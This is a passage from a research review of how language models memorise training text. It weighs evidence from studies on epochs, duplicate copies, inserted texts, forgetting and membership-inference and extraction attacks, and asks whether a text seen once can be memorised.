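| 140 million | 500,000 | 2 of 20 | 0.864 |
| 140 million | 500,000 | 3 of 20 | 0.944 |

Scores rose with more epochs in every multi-epoch run and approached 1.0 after 13 epochs in the last one. It is harder to say how much of this rise is due to repetition, because other things changed too.

The two finished 44-million-parameter models had the same total amount of training, but the two-epoch model used half as many different texts. All of its texts appeared in the second half of its training, whereas half of the one-epoch model's texts appeared only in the first half. Since recent texts are easier to detect, timing could explain some of the difference between 0.620 and 0.744.

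Comparing the two-epoch model with itself after one epoch avoids both problems, because the texts are the same and the model has just completed a full pass over them at each point. But after one epoch the model had done only half its training, and its learning rate, which normally falls during a run, was probably still fairly high. The two comparisons have different faults, yet AUC rises by about 0.12 in each, so repetition is the most plausible common cause.

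A smaller corpus can increase leakage even without repetition. After one epoch on about a million texts, a 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.753, compared with 0.678 when it was trained on the compute-optimal 7 million texts. On very small corpora the AUC fell below 0.7 again, perhaps because the model had hardly begun to learn. Differences in corpus size are a more severe problem in Duan and colleagues' comparison, since their 14-epoch model was trained on a fourteenth as many different tokens as the one-epoch model.

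The ten-epoch run kept the corpus fixed, but the rise in its AUC from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the tenth probably exaggerates the effect of the extra epochs. A separate one-epoch run with the same size of model and corpus scored 0.678. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference between the two one-epoch scores to chance variation and substantially different learning rates. If the learning rate was still high after the first of ten epochs, each new batch would have overwritten more of what the model had learned from earlier ones. The rise between the finished one-epoch and ten-epoch models is 0.12, about half as large. The shape of the learning-rate schedule seems to matter much less, as the AUC was 0.676 with a straight-line decline and 0.675 with the usual curve.

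The number of times a model sees a text doesn't determine the risk of leakage by itself. Two epochs over 500,000 texts produced a higher AUC than ten epochs over 7 million. This fits hypothesis C, that a text's share of the training matters as well as how often the model sees it. It also fits Morris and colleagues' capacity estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that capacity, a 140-million-parameter model can store about 72 bits for each of 7 million texts, but about 1,000 bits for each of 500,000.

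More epochs did not clearly help the attacker identify texts with near certainty. When Hayes and colleagues allowed very few false alarms, the attack on the 44-million-parameter model found no more training texts after the second epoch than after the first, and sometimes fewer. The ten-epoch run showed a similar reversal. They suspect that small differences between training runs caused these results, since such differences have a large effect when so few texts are involved. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that repetition exposes the average text more, but not that it exposes the most vulnerable texts more.

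### Detecting a text without extracting it

Hayes and colleagues tested whether texts that are easy to detect as training data are also easy to extract. They took the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be training data for a compute-optimal model with 140 million parameters, trained for one epoch. Of these, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

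Given its first 50 tokens, the easiest text to extract had a probability of about 0.0067 per attempt, so an attacker would need about 340 attempts for a 90% chance of success. For most of the others, the probability was below 10⁻⁴³, so no realistic number of attempts would be enough. The team found no correlation between how easily they could detect a text and how easily they could extract it.

Membership inference relies on a change in loss, which can be small, while extraction requires the loss itself to be very low. Suppose that training on a text lowers its loss from 2.06 to 2.00 per token. An attacker with enough reference models might detect that change. The probability of generating 50 tokens of the text exactly is e^(−50 × loss), so it rises about twentyfold, from roughly 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, but the text is still impossible to extract in practice. Even a probability of 0.0067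 would require the loss to fall to 0.1 per token.

Conversely, an attacker could easily extract a software licence that has hundreds of copies in the corpus, but would struggle to tell whether one particular copy was in the data.

Testing for membership can miss what matters for privacy, because a text that differs from a training text by one word could still contain someone's full medical history. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in each of a set of training texts with another random token. They then applied the loss attack with a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of new texts, and it flagged none of the altered ones.

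Hayes and colleagues tested extraction only on the texts that the membership attack ranked highest, so the model may have been able to reproduce others, such as heavily duplicated ones. The model was also less than a tenth the size of the largest GPT-2. These tests measured extraction after only one epoch, so they don't show how much further epochs would raise it. *The Secret Sharer* provides better evidence on that. It found that the exposure of canaries in much smaller models rose over the first few epochs.

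### Does leakage follow the gap?

Since extra epochs raise average leakage, hypothesis A might still be true in a weaker form. Each further pass would lower the loss on training texts more than on new ones, and the wider gap would make the training texts easier to detect. Training for a single epoch would then reduce leakage without eliminating it, as Hayes and colleagues found. Two studies from 2026 measured both this gap and the success of attacks in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of texts.

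*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 on a dataset of news articles. A new attack had an AUC of 0.895 after one epoch and 0.957 after three. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen texts, it identified 54% of the training texts after one epoch and 90% after three. AUC and the generalisation gap rose together across the three checkpoints, as hypothesis A predicts, but so did the number of times the model had seen each training text, so the result fits hypothesis C equally well.

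*JUMP* (2026) compared one epoch of fine-tuning with two in a diffusion language model, keeping the texts, learning rate and other settings the same. The table shows averages over six kinds of text.

| | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on training texts | 2.427 | 2.388 |
| Loss on new texts | 2.443 | 2.418 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| AUC of the simple loss attack | 0.502 | 0.506 |
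| AUC of the paper's own attack | 0.526 | 0.732 |

The gap and the leakage both grew, which supports the modest form of hypothesis A. But the second epoch also lowered the loss on new texts, so the model had not overfit in the sense of getting worse on unseen data. After two epochs, the gap was only about 1% of the loss, compared with 10% for GPT-2. The simple attack, whose success depends directly on the gap in Yeom and colleagues' formula, still did hardly better than guessing. A developer who relied on either measure would have concluded that the second epoch was harmless, but the stronger attack could already rank 73% of pairs correctly.

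## What decides which texts are memorised in a single pass?

After one epoch of training, a model can reproduce one text from its corpus but show no trace of another. The number of epochs can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both texts. Most research into the causes has looked at how many copies of a text the corpus contains, how large the model and corpus are, and when in training the copies appear.

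### Copies in the corpus

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs repeated 61,036 times in C4, even though the corpus's developers had already removed repeated paragraphs. They wrote two tools to remove more duplicates. One deletes repeated strings of at least 50 tokens and removed about 7% of C4's tokens. The other deletes near-duplicate documents and removed about 3% of C4's documents.

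The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version of C4 and generated 100,000 samples from each without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
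| Repeated strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one epoch, removing duplicates cut copying by a factor of 10 to 14. The second epoch had a much smaller effect: copying rose by 40% and 22% in the two deduplicated models and fell slightly in the original one. The team trained only one large model on each version, so these smaller differences may be due to chance.

Kandpal and colleagues generated text from models trained on web corpora and counted how often each 100-character training string appeared. A string with 10 copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a string with one. If the models had reproduced strings in proportion to their frequency, it would have appeared only 10 times as often. This suggests that the rate grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies, so a second copy would make a string about eight times as likely to appear.

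Kandpal and colleagues also generated a million samples from each of two models trained by Lee and colleagues. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character strings from its training data. The model trained on a version without repeated strings produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

### Model size and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They gave each model the beginning of a training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Most text in the Pile has few copies, so they sampled equal numbers of sequences at each level of repetition.

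The share of sequences a model could complete rose in a straight line with the logarithm of three things: the number of parameters, the number of copies and the length of the prompt. For model size, a tenfold increase added 19 percentage points:

change in share completed = 19 points × log₁₀(new size / old size)

The model with 1.3 billion parameters completed about 40% of the sequences. By this formula, a model with 6 billion should complete about 13 points more, or 53%, and each doubling of size adds nearly 6 points. A GPT-2 model about the size of the smaller model, but not trained on the Pile, completed only about 6%, so most of the 40% was memorisation rather than good guessing.

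Longer prompts had a similar effect. The largest model completed 33% of sequences after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450, a gain of about 10 percentage points for each doubling of prompt length. As in the GPT-2 study, short prompts missed much of what the model had memorised.

These percentages come from a sample full of repeated text, and the models rarely reproduced sequences that appeared only a few times. Carlini and colleagues estimated from a random sample that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

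In one comparison, training data mattered more than model size. Carlini and colleagues found that a 66-billion-parameter OPT model completed a smaller share of sequences from the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. They could not tell whether this was because OPT's developers had removed duplicates from their corpus or because that corpus overlapped only partly with the Pile.

The studies so far share a weakness because text with many copies differs from other text in other ways too. In C4, for example, another family of models memorised sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than those with 159 to 196. Most sequences in the less repeated group were mainly blank space, which is easy to predict.

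### Copies inserted at random

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. They used book passages, Wikipedia articles, test questions and biographies of invented people, and removed matching text beforehand so that the counts would be accurate. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, in a single pass. For each model, they trained a matching one without the insertions.

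The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, so even memorising all of them would hardly have widened the generalisation gap. Hypothesis A therefore predicts almost no memorisation in these models.

How much the models memorised depended on the size of the corpus as well as the number of copies of a text. For a given number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised texts less well on nearly all tests when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this effect dilution, and it supports hypothesis C, that the risk depends on how often a model trains on a text relative to other texts.

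However, a text's share of the corpus isn't enough to predict memorisation. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted test questions in training data and compared models' scores on them with their scores on unseen questions. With 12 copies of each planted question, a 124-million-parameter model scored 18 points higher on the planted questions after training on twice the compute-optimal amount of data. After training on 15 times the compute-optimal amount, the difference was within chance variation.

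But when Bordt and colleagues increased the model and the corpus together, keeping training compute-optimal, memorisation did not fall. Four copies of each question gave a 124-million-parameter model an advantage of 6 points and a 1.6-billion-parameter model an advantage of 16. The larger model's corpus was about 13 times the size, so each question was a much smaller share of it, but the extra parameters more than offset this dilution.

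Wei and colleagues' membership tests show how model size and the number of copies of a text trade off. The table gives the AUC of a simple loss attack on models trained on 500 billion tokens. The last column gives the AUC for a control model that had not trained on the biographies.

| Copies | Biographies, 8 billion parameters | Biographies, 1 billion | Book passages, 8 billion | Book passages, 1 billion | Biographies, 8 billion, no insertions |
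|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.506 | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.504 | 0.499 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.696 | 0.732 | 0.552 | 0.519 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.996 | 0.730 | 0.486 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.516 |

The larger model needed about a quarter as many copies as the smaller one to reach similar scores. Its scores at 16 copies are close to the smaller model's at 64, for both kinds of text.

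When a text appears only once in the training data, the attack scores are barely above chance. On book passages, the larger model scored 0.539 and the control scored 0.522, so only a small part of the larger model's score can come from having trained on them. A more refined attack scored slightly higher, at 0.571 on biographies and 0.580 on test questions, compared with 0.500 and 0.510 for the control. A single copy also raised accuracy on three sets of test questions in models trained on 100 billion tokens. One copy can therefore have a measurable effect on average, but these tests don't show that anyone could extract the text. Other insertion experiments test extraction more directly.

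Extracting a passage generally took more copies than detecting it. With four copies of a Wikipedia passage in its training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens already had a significantly lower loss on the passage than a model trained without it. But when Wei and colleagues prompted the model with the first 50 tokens and tested for an exact continuation, a difference appeared only at 16 copies.

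Sixteen copies were also enough to expose personal details. Attacks that supplied the same model with most of a biography recovered the missing detail with close to 100% accuracy. However, some of these attacks only had to pick the right answer from a short list, and most attackers would not already know so much about the person. Attacks that started from a name alone did much worse. Every kind of attack recovered email addresses, but those using only a name never recovered a person's long identification number.

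Models can also memorise text from reworded copies. Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on biographies that were reworded in each copy. An attacker who knew all but one detail of a biography could pick the missing detail from a list 89% of the time, compared with 100% for exact copies. When the attacker knew only the name, attacks on heavily repeated biographies were more successful against this model than against the one trained on exact copies. A developer who removes only matching strings would therefore leave much of the risk in place.

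### When the copies come up

Wei and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with the same insertions confined to one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the tests found no sign that the final model had memorised them. When they all came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run. In checkpoints saved during training, memorisation of passages with 256 copies rose while the copies were appearing and then faded.

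All these models were trained on each text equally often, and each text made up the same share of the training. Memorisation therefore also depends on how much training follows a text's last appearance, which should be added to Hypothesis C.

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* that a model can forget training examples quickly. They trained a 110-million-parameter language model for one epoch on deduplicated C4 and inserted a single batch of canaries made of random tokens, with 1 to 100 copies of each. The canaries' exposure rose only to about 2 and fell back to 1, the level of random guessing, within 10,000 steps. Exposure started higher and took longer to fall for canaries with more copies.

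A speech-recognition model in the same study had memorised its canaries much better, after many epochs of training with 20 copies of each. Once the team removed the canaries from the training data, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in 10,000 steps, making them more than 300 times harder to guess. Exposure took another 40,000 steps to fall to about 2.

Forgetting may explain part of the dilution effect. If 16 copies of a text are spread evenly through training, they appear about 3,000 steps apart in Hubble's shorter run and 15,000 in the longer one. A model that forgets over roughly 10,000 steps would retain much of one copy when the next appears in the shorter run, but little in the longer run. This is only a suggestion, because the Hubble models are much larger than those Jagielski and colleagues studied and were trained on different data.

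Bordt and colleagues found that the effect of even 144 copies could fade completely. They planted questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued training on five times the compute-optimal amount of new data. By the end, the model did no better on the planted questions than on others. They also took a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, and trained it on four copies of several tests, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 25,000 more steps on ordinary data, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

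Part of the reason is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The fraction of an early update that remains directly in the parameters is:

fraction remaining = product over later steps of (1 − learning rate × weight decay)

With the settings Wei and colleagues report for their 100-billion-token models, weight decay would leave roughly half of an update made a quarter of the way through training. But the model had forgotten the inserted texts by the end of training, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Bordt and colleagues also found that models forgot faster than the formula predicts, and that they forgot even without weight decay. Later updates presumably overwrite much of what earlier ones stored.

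Bordt and colleagues warn against applying their results to privacy, because models might forget random strings or personal identifiers differently from test questions. Hubble's insertions included such identifiers, which eases this concern, although its timing experiments used only the smaller model. Apparent forgetting also shows only that known attacks fail. Jagielski and colleagues showed that, for a small image classifier, an attacker who knew all the training data and its exact order could still detect examples long after other attackers could not.

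### Does the training objective matter?

Some developers supplement ordinary next-token training with fill-in-the-middle training, which moves a passage from the middle of a document to the end so that the model predicts it from the text on both sides. This helps with tasks such as completing code.

von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, compared the two methods. They trained a pair of 3-billion-parameter models for one epoch on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts that they repeated between 1 and 128 times. The models performed almost identically on standard tests. To measure memorisation, the researchers supplied 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 32 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if this was at least 0.1%.

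Of about 337,000 passages, 3,279 (roughly 1.0%) were extractable from the ordinary model and 2,230 (roughly 0.7%) from the fill-in-the-middle model. The ordinary model's rate rose quickly with the first copies of a passage and then levelled off. The fill-in-the-middle model's rate rose more steadily and was higher at 128 copies, though for longer passages it needed more copies to overtake the ordinary model.

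This is probably because the ordinary model sees every copy of an excerpt in the same order, while the fill-in-the-middle model sees each copy split at different points. The fill-in-the-middle model spread its probabilities over more partial reconstructions and was less often confident about a long exact continuation. It still depended mainly on the text before the gap. When von Arx and Dieudonné replaced that text with an unrelated passage, the model lost most of its ability to recall the missing part. Replacing the text after the gap reduced recall much less.

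The training objective therefore affects how many copies a model needs, but neither objective prevented memorisation. The overall rates were low partly because the researchers tested random positions within the excerpts, and the models had memorised the beginnings much better.

### Are duplicates and epochs interchangeable?

Twelve copies in one epoch and one copy over 12 epochs give the same number of encounters, but they may lead to different amounts of memorisation.

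Additional epochs always spread the encounters with a text across training, because each epoch includes every text, whereas copies in a single pass may bunch together. If two copies fall at random, there is a one in four chance that both come in the first half of training, which leaves the model at least half the run to forget them. With two epochs, the second encounter always comes in the second half. Copies within one document, like the repeated links that GPT-2 memorised, come up almost at the same moment.

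It isn't clear which spacing of copies is worst for privacy. Bordt and colleagues found that models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly over training, even better than when they were concentrated near the end. But in Hubble, Wei and colleagues found that models remembered most when all the copies came in the last quarter of training. Wei and colleagues confined the copies to one period, while Bordt and colleagues placed them at random and compared questions by the average position of their copies. An average position in the middle of training could mean that the copies were spread evenly or that they were bunched there.

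Epochs and duplicates also differ in what the model trains on between encounters with a text. When Bordt and colleagues continued training on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, instead of on new data, the model stopped forgetting the planted questions before their effect had disappeared. Tirumala and colleagues saw forgetting level off in a similar way when they inserted a batch of text into multi-epoch training on Wikipedia articles, and larger models retained more of the batch. So a model may forget less between encounters during many epochs over a small corpus than in a single pass over new text.

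The third difference is how much of the corpus repeats. In Hubble, nearly all the text around the insertions was new and the model soon forgot it, so the inserted texts had little competition for the model's capacity. With additional epochs, every text repeats and competes for that capacity.

Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that duplicates have the stronger effect. In a model with 117 million parameters, doubling the number of epochs made training strings come up about three times as often, whatever their number of copies. Combined with the roughly cubic effect of copies, this gives:

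rate of copying ∝ copies³ × epochs^1.6

Doubling the copies multiplies the rate by about 8, while doubling the epochs multiplies it by about 3. The two exponents would be equal if only the total number of encounters mattered. However, the strings with many copies were not a random selection and may have been easier to learn, which would exaggerate the effect of copies. The comparison of epochs also used checkpoints from a single training run, in which the learning rate was probably changing too.

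None of these studies compared the two kinds of repetition while keeping everything else the same. To do so, experimenters could insert random texts into two training runs of 96 billion tokens each. One run would pass once over 96 billion different tokens, with 16 copies of each inserted text. The other would pass 16 times over 6 billion tokens, with one copy of each. In both runs, the model would see each inserted text 16 times and the text would make up the same share of training. The experimenters could also match the timing. Only the surrounding text would differ, being new in one run and repeated in the other. Models should memorise more of the inserted texts in the 16-epoch run if they forget more slowly on repeated data, but less if the rest of the corpus competes for capacity when it repeats.

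## Can a text seen only once be memorised?

The strongest form of hypothesis B is that a model can memorise a text after training on it once. If so, a home address that appears on one web page could leak from a model trained for one epoch, and removing duplicates would not prevent it. Under hypothesis C, the model should retain little or nothing of such a text. GPT-2's random strings don't help decide between the two hypotheses, because each string occurred at least 10 times within its single document and the model trained for about 12 epochs.

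### Memories that seem to come and go

The main evidence that models can memorise a text seen only once comes from *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025), which followed individual sequences through the training of two open models, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and Amber with 7 billion. Both were trained on deduplicated data.

Each model was given the first 32 tokens of a sequence and generated the next 64, always choosing the most likely token. The output was scored by its edit distance from the real text, which is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to make the two match. This distance is 0 for a perfect copy and close to 64 if the two have almost nothing in common. To avoid trivial cases, the test included only sequences that appeared once and that the compressor zlib could shrink by no more than a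 fifth.

The researchers tested Pythia every 3,000 steps between steps 10,000 and 43,000. The model had not memorised the vast majority of the sequences. The edit distance for individual sequences went up and down, but the average did not trend upward, as it would have if the model were steadily forgetting. Some sequences had a distance above 50 at step 10,000 and below 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although the model had not trained on them again. The researchers call these latent memories.

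They also recovered latent sequences artificially by making 200 copies of the model, adding a little random noise to every parameter in each, and keeping the output closest to the real text. This did not recover sequences that had stayed unmemorised or that the model had yet to train on. Drawing 200 samples at each of four temperatures from the unaltered model did not recover the latent sequences.

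These sudden returns may occur because the text was fairly probable all along. When a model always picks the most likely token, one early mistake can make the rest of the output wrong. Suppose it gives the correct third token a probability of 0.49 and a wrong one 0.50. A tiny change to the parameters could reverse the order, and the remaining 61 tokens might then come out right. Random sampling can also miss the text, because each of the 64 tokens is another chance to go wrong. This explanation fits the team's finding that latent sequences had a lower loss than the others.

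It is less clear that a single encounter produced this probability. Duan, Khona and colleagues selected latent sequences because a later checkpoint could reproduce them, but they did not select the unseen sequences that way. A model trained on hundreds of similar disclaimers might produce a particular one at some checkpoints and not at others without having memorised that copy. A fairer control would be unseen sequences that a later checkpoint also reproduces before training on them.

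The paper's two detailed examples look like text of this kind. One is an automated Spanish message directing people to another chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system. The other is a blog disclaimer telling readers to check product claims with the manufacturer. At all three checkpoints shown, the model reproduced the disclaimer's stock sentence almost exactly but never got the blog's next sentence right.

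The team's way of counting could easily miss such repetition. They counted a training example as a repeat only if it shared a stretch of at least 30 tokens with the sequence, and they searched only the period of training under study. A version of the disclaimer with one word changed every 25 tokens would not count. They also don't report how many latent memories they found in total, so we can't tell how common these are.

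### Texts that only look rare

Similar doubts apply to a larger collection of rare memorised text. Eichin and colleagues take the terms "recitation" and "recollection" from Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024). *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* sorted everything that a series of Pythia models could complete word for word after a 32-token prompt into three categories. Recitation covered sequences with more than five copies, reconstruction covered sequences that follow a simple pattern, such as counting upwards or repeating a phrase, and recollection covered the rest.

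Recitation made up most of the memorised text in every model, but recollection grew fastest with model size, from 4.49% of memorised sequences at 70 million parameters to 11.34% at 12 billion. Recollection's share also grew faster than the other categories' shares during most of the largest model's training. If recollection is real memorisation of rare text, larger models pose a greater risk to people whose details appear only once or twice in the training data.

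But a recollected sequence can have up to five copies. The finished models had also trained on about 300 billion tokens from a deduplicated corpus of roughly 200 billion, so they trained on about half of it twice. Prashanth and colleagues also found that much of the recollected prose they looked at was legal or religious text, which is usually common. They suspected that small differences in translation or numbering had made each version look rare.

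*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, by Huang, Yang and Potts, examined this possibility. They took 2,500 sequences that a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorised, picked 16 tokens from each and searched for them in about a tenth of the training data. They estimated that 94% of the sequences occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, which is at least about 20 times in the whole corpus. They sorted the other 6%, about 150 sequences, by hand.

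| Type | Share of the rare-looking sequences | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard wording around details that the prompt usually supplies | Code that returns a named variable |
| Variation | 21% | Common text with different spacing, punctuation or wording | A US court rule on expert evidence with unusual line breaks |
| Induction | 17% | A pattern that the model can simply continue | A table of rising numbers |
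| Composition | 8% | Common pieces combined by a rule visible in the prompt | Medical abbreviations followed by their full names |

For the examples they print, Huang and colleagues found that a checkpoint saved before the sequence came up in training could already produce it or a close variant, so the model can't have learned to do this from seeing the sequence. The types also matter for privacy, because a model that can complete a form letter only because the prompt contains the recipient's name hasn't revealed who the recipient was.

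A sample of 150 sequences can't rule out rare exceptions, though. About 0.9% of the corpus was memorised by the study's measure, and 6% of that looked rare. If 1% of the rare-looking sequences were real memories of a single encounter, a sample of 150 would still have a 22% chance of containing none. At that rate, a corpus of 200 billion tokens would contain more than 8,000 such passages, each 128 tokens long.

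Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, looked for a difference inside the models by training small neural networks to classify sequences from attention weights alone. These weights record how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it processes a text. The networks often confused recollection with the other categories, with an F1 score of 64.7%. When the researchers divided memorised text into just two groups, "guessed" and "recalled", and kept unmemorised text as a third, the lowest F1 score for any category was 89.0%.

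Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorisation from only a few copies may be illusory. Their result undermines the idea that recollection is a separate mechanism, but it provides little evidence about how many times a model must see a text to memorise it, since a model could use the same mechanism to recall a text it had seen once and a text it had seen a thousand times.

The rare passages that Eichin and colleagues studied are better candidates for real memorisation, because the researchers excluded code and sequences that repeat themselves. But these passages could also have up to five copies, and the counts could miss altered versions.

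### Why copies are hard to count

An experiment with OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, shows how misleading such counts can be. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) collected 1,000 sequences that a 1-billion-parameter version had memorised, many of them from software licences. The researchers deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model. Given the first 25 tokens of each sequence, the new model still produced the correct next 25 for a significant fraction of the sequences.

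An exact count found none of these sequences in the new model's training data. For licences, the most likely explanation is near-duplicates. Developers add their own names and dates to a standard licence, so a passage that includes "Copyright 2014 Jane Smith" may occur once even though the words around the name occur thousands of times. An exact count of one can therefore be as misleading as a count of zero.

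Even shorter overlaps seem to matter. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) paired sequences that a model memorised during fine-tuning with sequences that it did not. The two in each pair had nearly the same initial loss and responded similarly to one training step. In every comparison except one, which used the Enron emails, eight-token fragments of the memorised sequences' endings occurred more often elsewhere in the fine-tuning data than those of the other sequences. Multiplying the number of copies of a text by the number of epochs can therefore understate how often a model has trained on parts of it.

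A personal detail may therefore appear in the training data more often than a developer's search suggests. For example, ten websites might publish the same address with different punctuation and surrounding text. A model that reproduced the address would be leaking private information, but it would have seen the address more than once.

### Memory or prediction?

Even an accurate count would not show whether a model remembered a text or predicted it. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the text, but *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) points out that the need to retrain has limited such studies to a small scale. Cooper and colleagues instead compare the text with similar texts that the model never saw.

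Suppose a researcher suspects that a model has memorised a passage from a 2022 Wikipedia article. She finds 19 passages of the same length from articles written after the model's training data ended. She gives the model the opening of each of the 20 passages and calculates the probability that it would produce the exact ending.

If the model has not memorised the 2022 passage, that passage is just another one of the same kind, and it is equally likely to have any rank from first to twentieth. It then has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first. So if the researcher claims memorisation only when the suspect passage ranks first, she will wrongly accuse 5% of passages that the model never saw. Statisticians call this a conformal test, and its p-value is:

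p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (number of unseen passages + 1)

If no unseen passage scores as high, p is 1/20, or 0.05. If two do, p is 3/20, or 0.15, and she makes no claim. A stricter test needs more unseen passages, because with 19 the p-value cannot fall below 0.05.

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from 2021 to 2023 that were in its training data and 5,000 from 2024 that were not. Given a 50-token prompt, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, a rate about 24% as high. Without the unseen passages for comparison, the whole 7.54% would have looked like memorisation.

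For 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% comes from a single supposedly unseen ending that the model got right, and that ending turned out to be in the training data. Long exact matches are therefore much better evidence of memorisation than short ones.

The test is reliable only if the two sets of passages are closely matched. As in earlier membership tests, differences between older and newer articles could be mistaken for memorisation. The two periods are close together, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

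A model can also show clear signs of memorisation without ever being likely to output the text. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on four books in its training data, comparing each with a later book by the same author. They first removed older quotations from the later books, such as the Edgar Allan Poe quotation in the Hunger Games novel. In the remaining text, the most probable 50-token passage in each later book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

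A model that gives a 50-token passage a probability of 10⁻²¹ has given each correct token an average probability of about 0.38. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* scored above the highest-scoring passage in the book's unseen counterpart. But an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the novel word for word. For a 95% chance of extracting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

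These thresholds are less rigorous than the Wikipedia test. Each is the highest score in one comparison book, and passages from the same book are not independent, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The test distinguishes memory from prediction, but bestsellers have many copies and quotations online, so the result can't show how many encounters produced the memory or whether one would have been enough.

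### Inserting a text once

Researchers can avoid most of the counting problem by adding a new text to the training data themselves. Huang and colleagues chose 16 passages from documents published after the Pile was compiled, and checked that the passages had no long overlaps with it. They resumed training Pythia models of 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters from step 80,000, put a 224-token passage in the first batch and continued for 200 steps.

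Every 10 steps, the researchers prompted the model with stretches of 8 to 64 tokens from the passage and recorded the length of its longest correct continuation. These continuations became much shorter as the batch size increased, because each passage then made up less of the update. With 128 examples in a batch, the larger model's continuations peaked at an average of about 12 tokens, 25 to 100 steps after it saw the passage. When the researchers shuffled the tokens in each passage, the average was about 5.

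Twelve tokens is roughly a short sentence, and even that may overstate how much the model memorised. The score is the best result from several hundred prompts, and OLMo's results on 10-token endings show that a good model can guess nearly that many tokens. Much of the result for shuffled text may also be luck rather than memorisation, because it did not change with batch size or model size.

The conditions also favoured memorisation. The learning rate was about twice its normal value at that stage of training. The researchers had also reset the optimiser, the part of the training software that scales each update, and they note elsewhere that this gives the first few batches too much influence. The passage made up 1/128 of the tokens in its batch of 128 examples, but would have made up only about 1/9,400 of one of Pythia's original batches, which had 1,024 examples of 2,048 tokens each. Huang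 and colleagues conclude that models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary sequence after seeing it once in ordinary training.

That conclusion may not hold for much larger models. In another experiment, the same team repeatedly inserted passages into training, starting from checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. Later checkpoints memorised longer stretches from the same number of encounters. A 2.8-billion-parameter model also memorised more after 20 encounters than a 160-million-parameter model after 40.

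A better model can predict more of each passage, so it probably has less to memorise. For the smallest model, a matching model that hadn't trained on the memorised passages could predict about a quarter of their tokens. The number of times a model must see a passage to memorise it could therefore keep falling as models improve. Larger training batches would have the opposite effect, and the experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger at the scale of current models.

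The insertion test also used a strict measure, counting only runs that the model got exactly right by choosing the most likely token each time. The results for books show that a model can assign a passage far more probability than it would an unseen one and still fail such a test. One encounter might have raised the probability of all 16 passages in this way without lengthening the runs much. Sixteen passages are also too few to reveal an effect that occurs in one text in a thousand.

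Inserting a single copy of a text slightly raised average membership scores in the Hubble experiments, which is some evidence that one exposure leaves a trace. This supports a weak form of hypothesis B, but none of these studies shows that a model can reproduce an arbitrary passage after training on it once.

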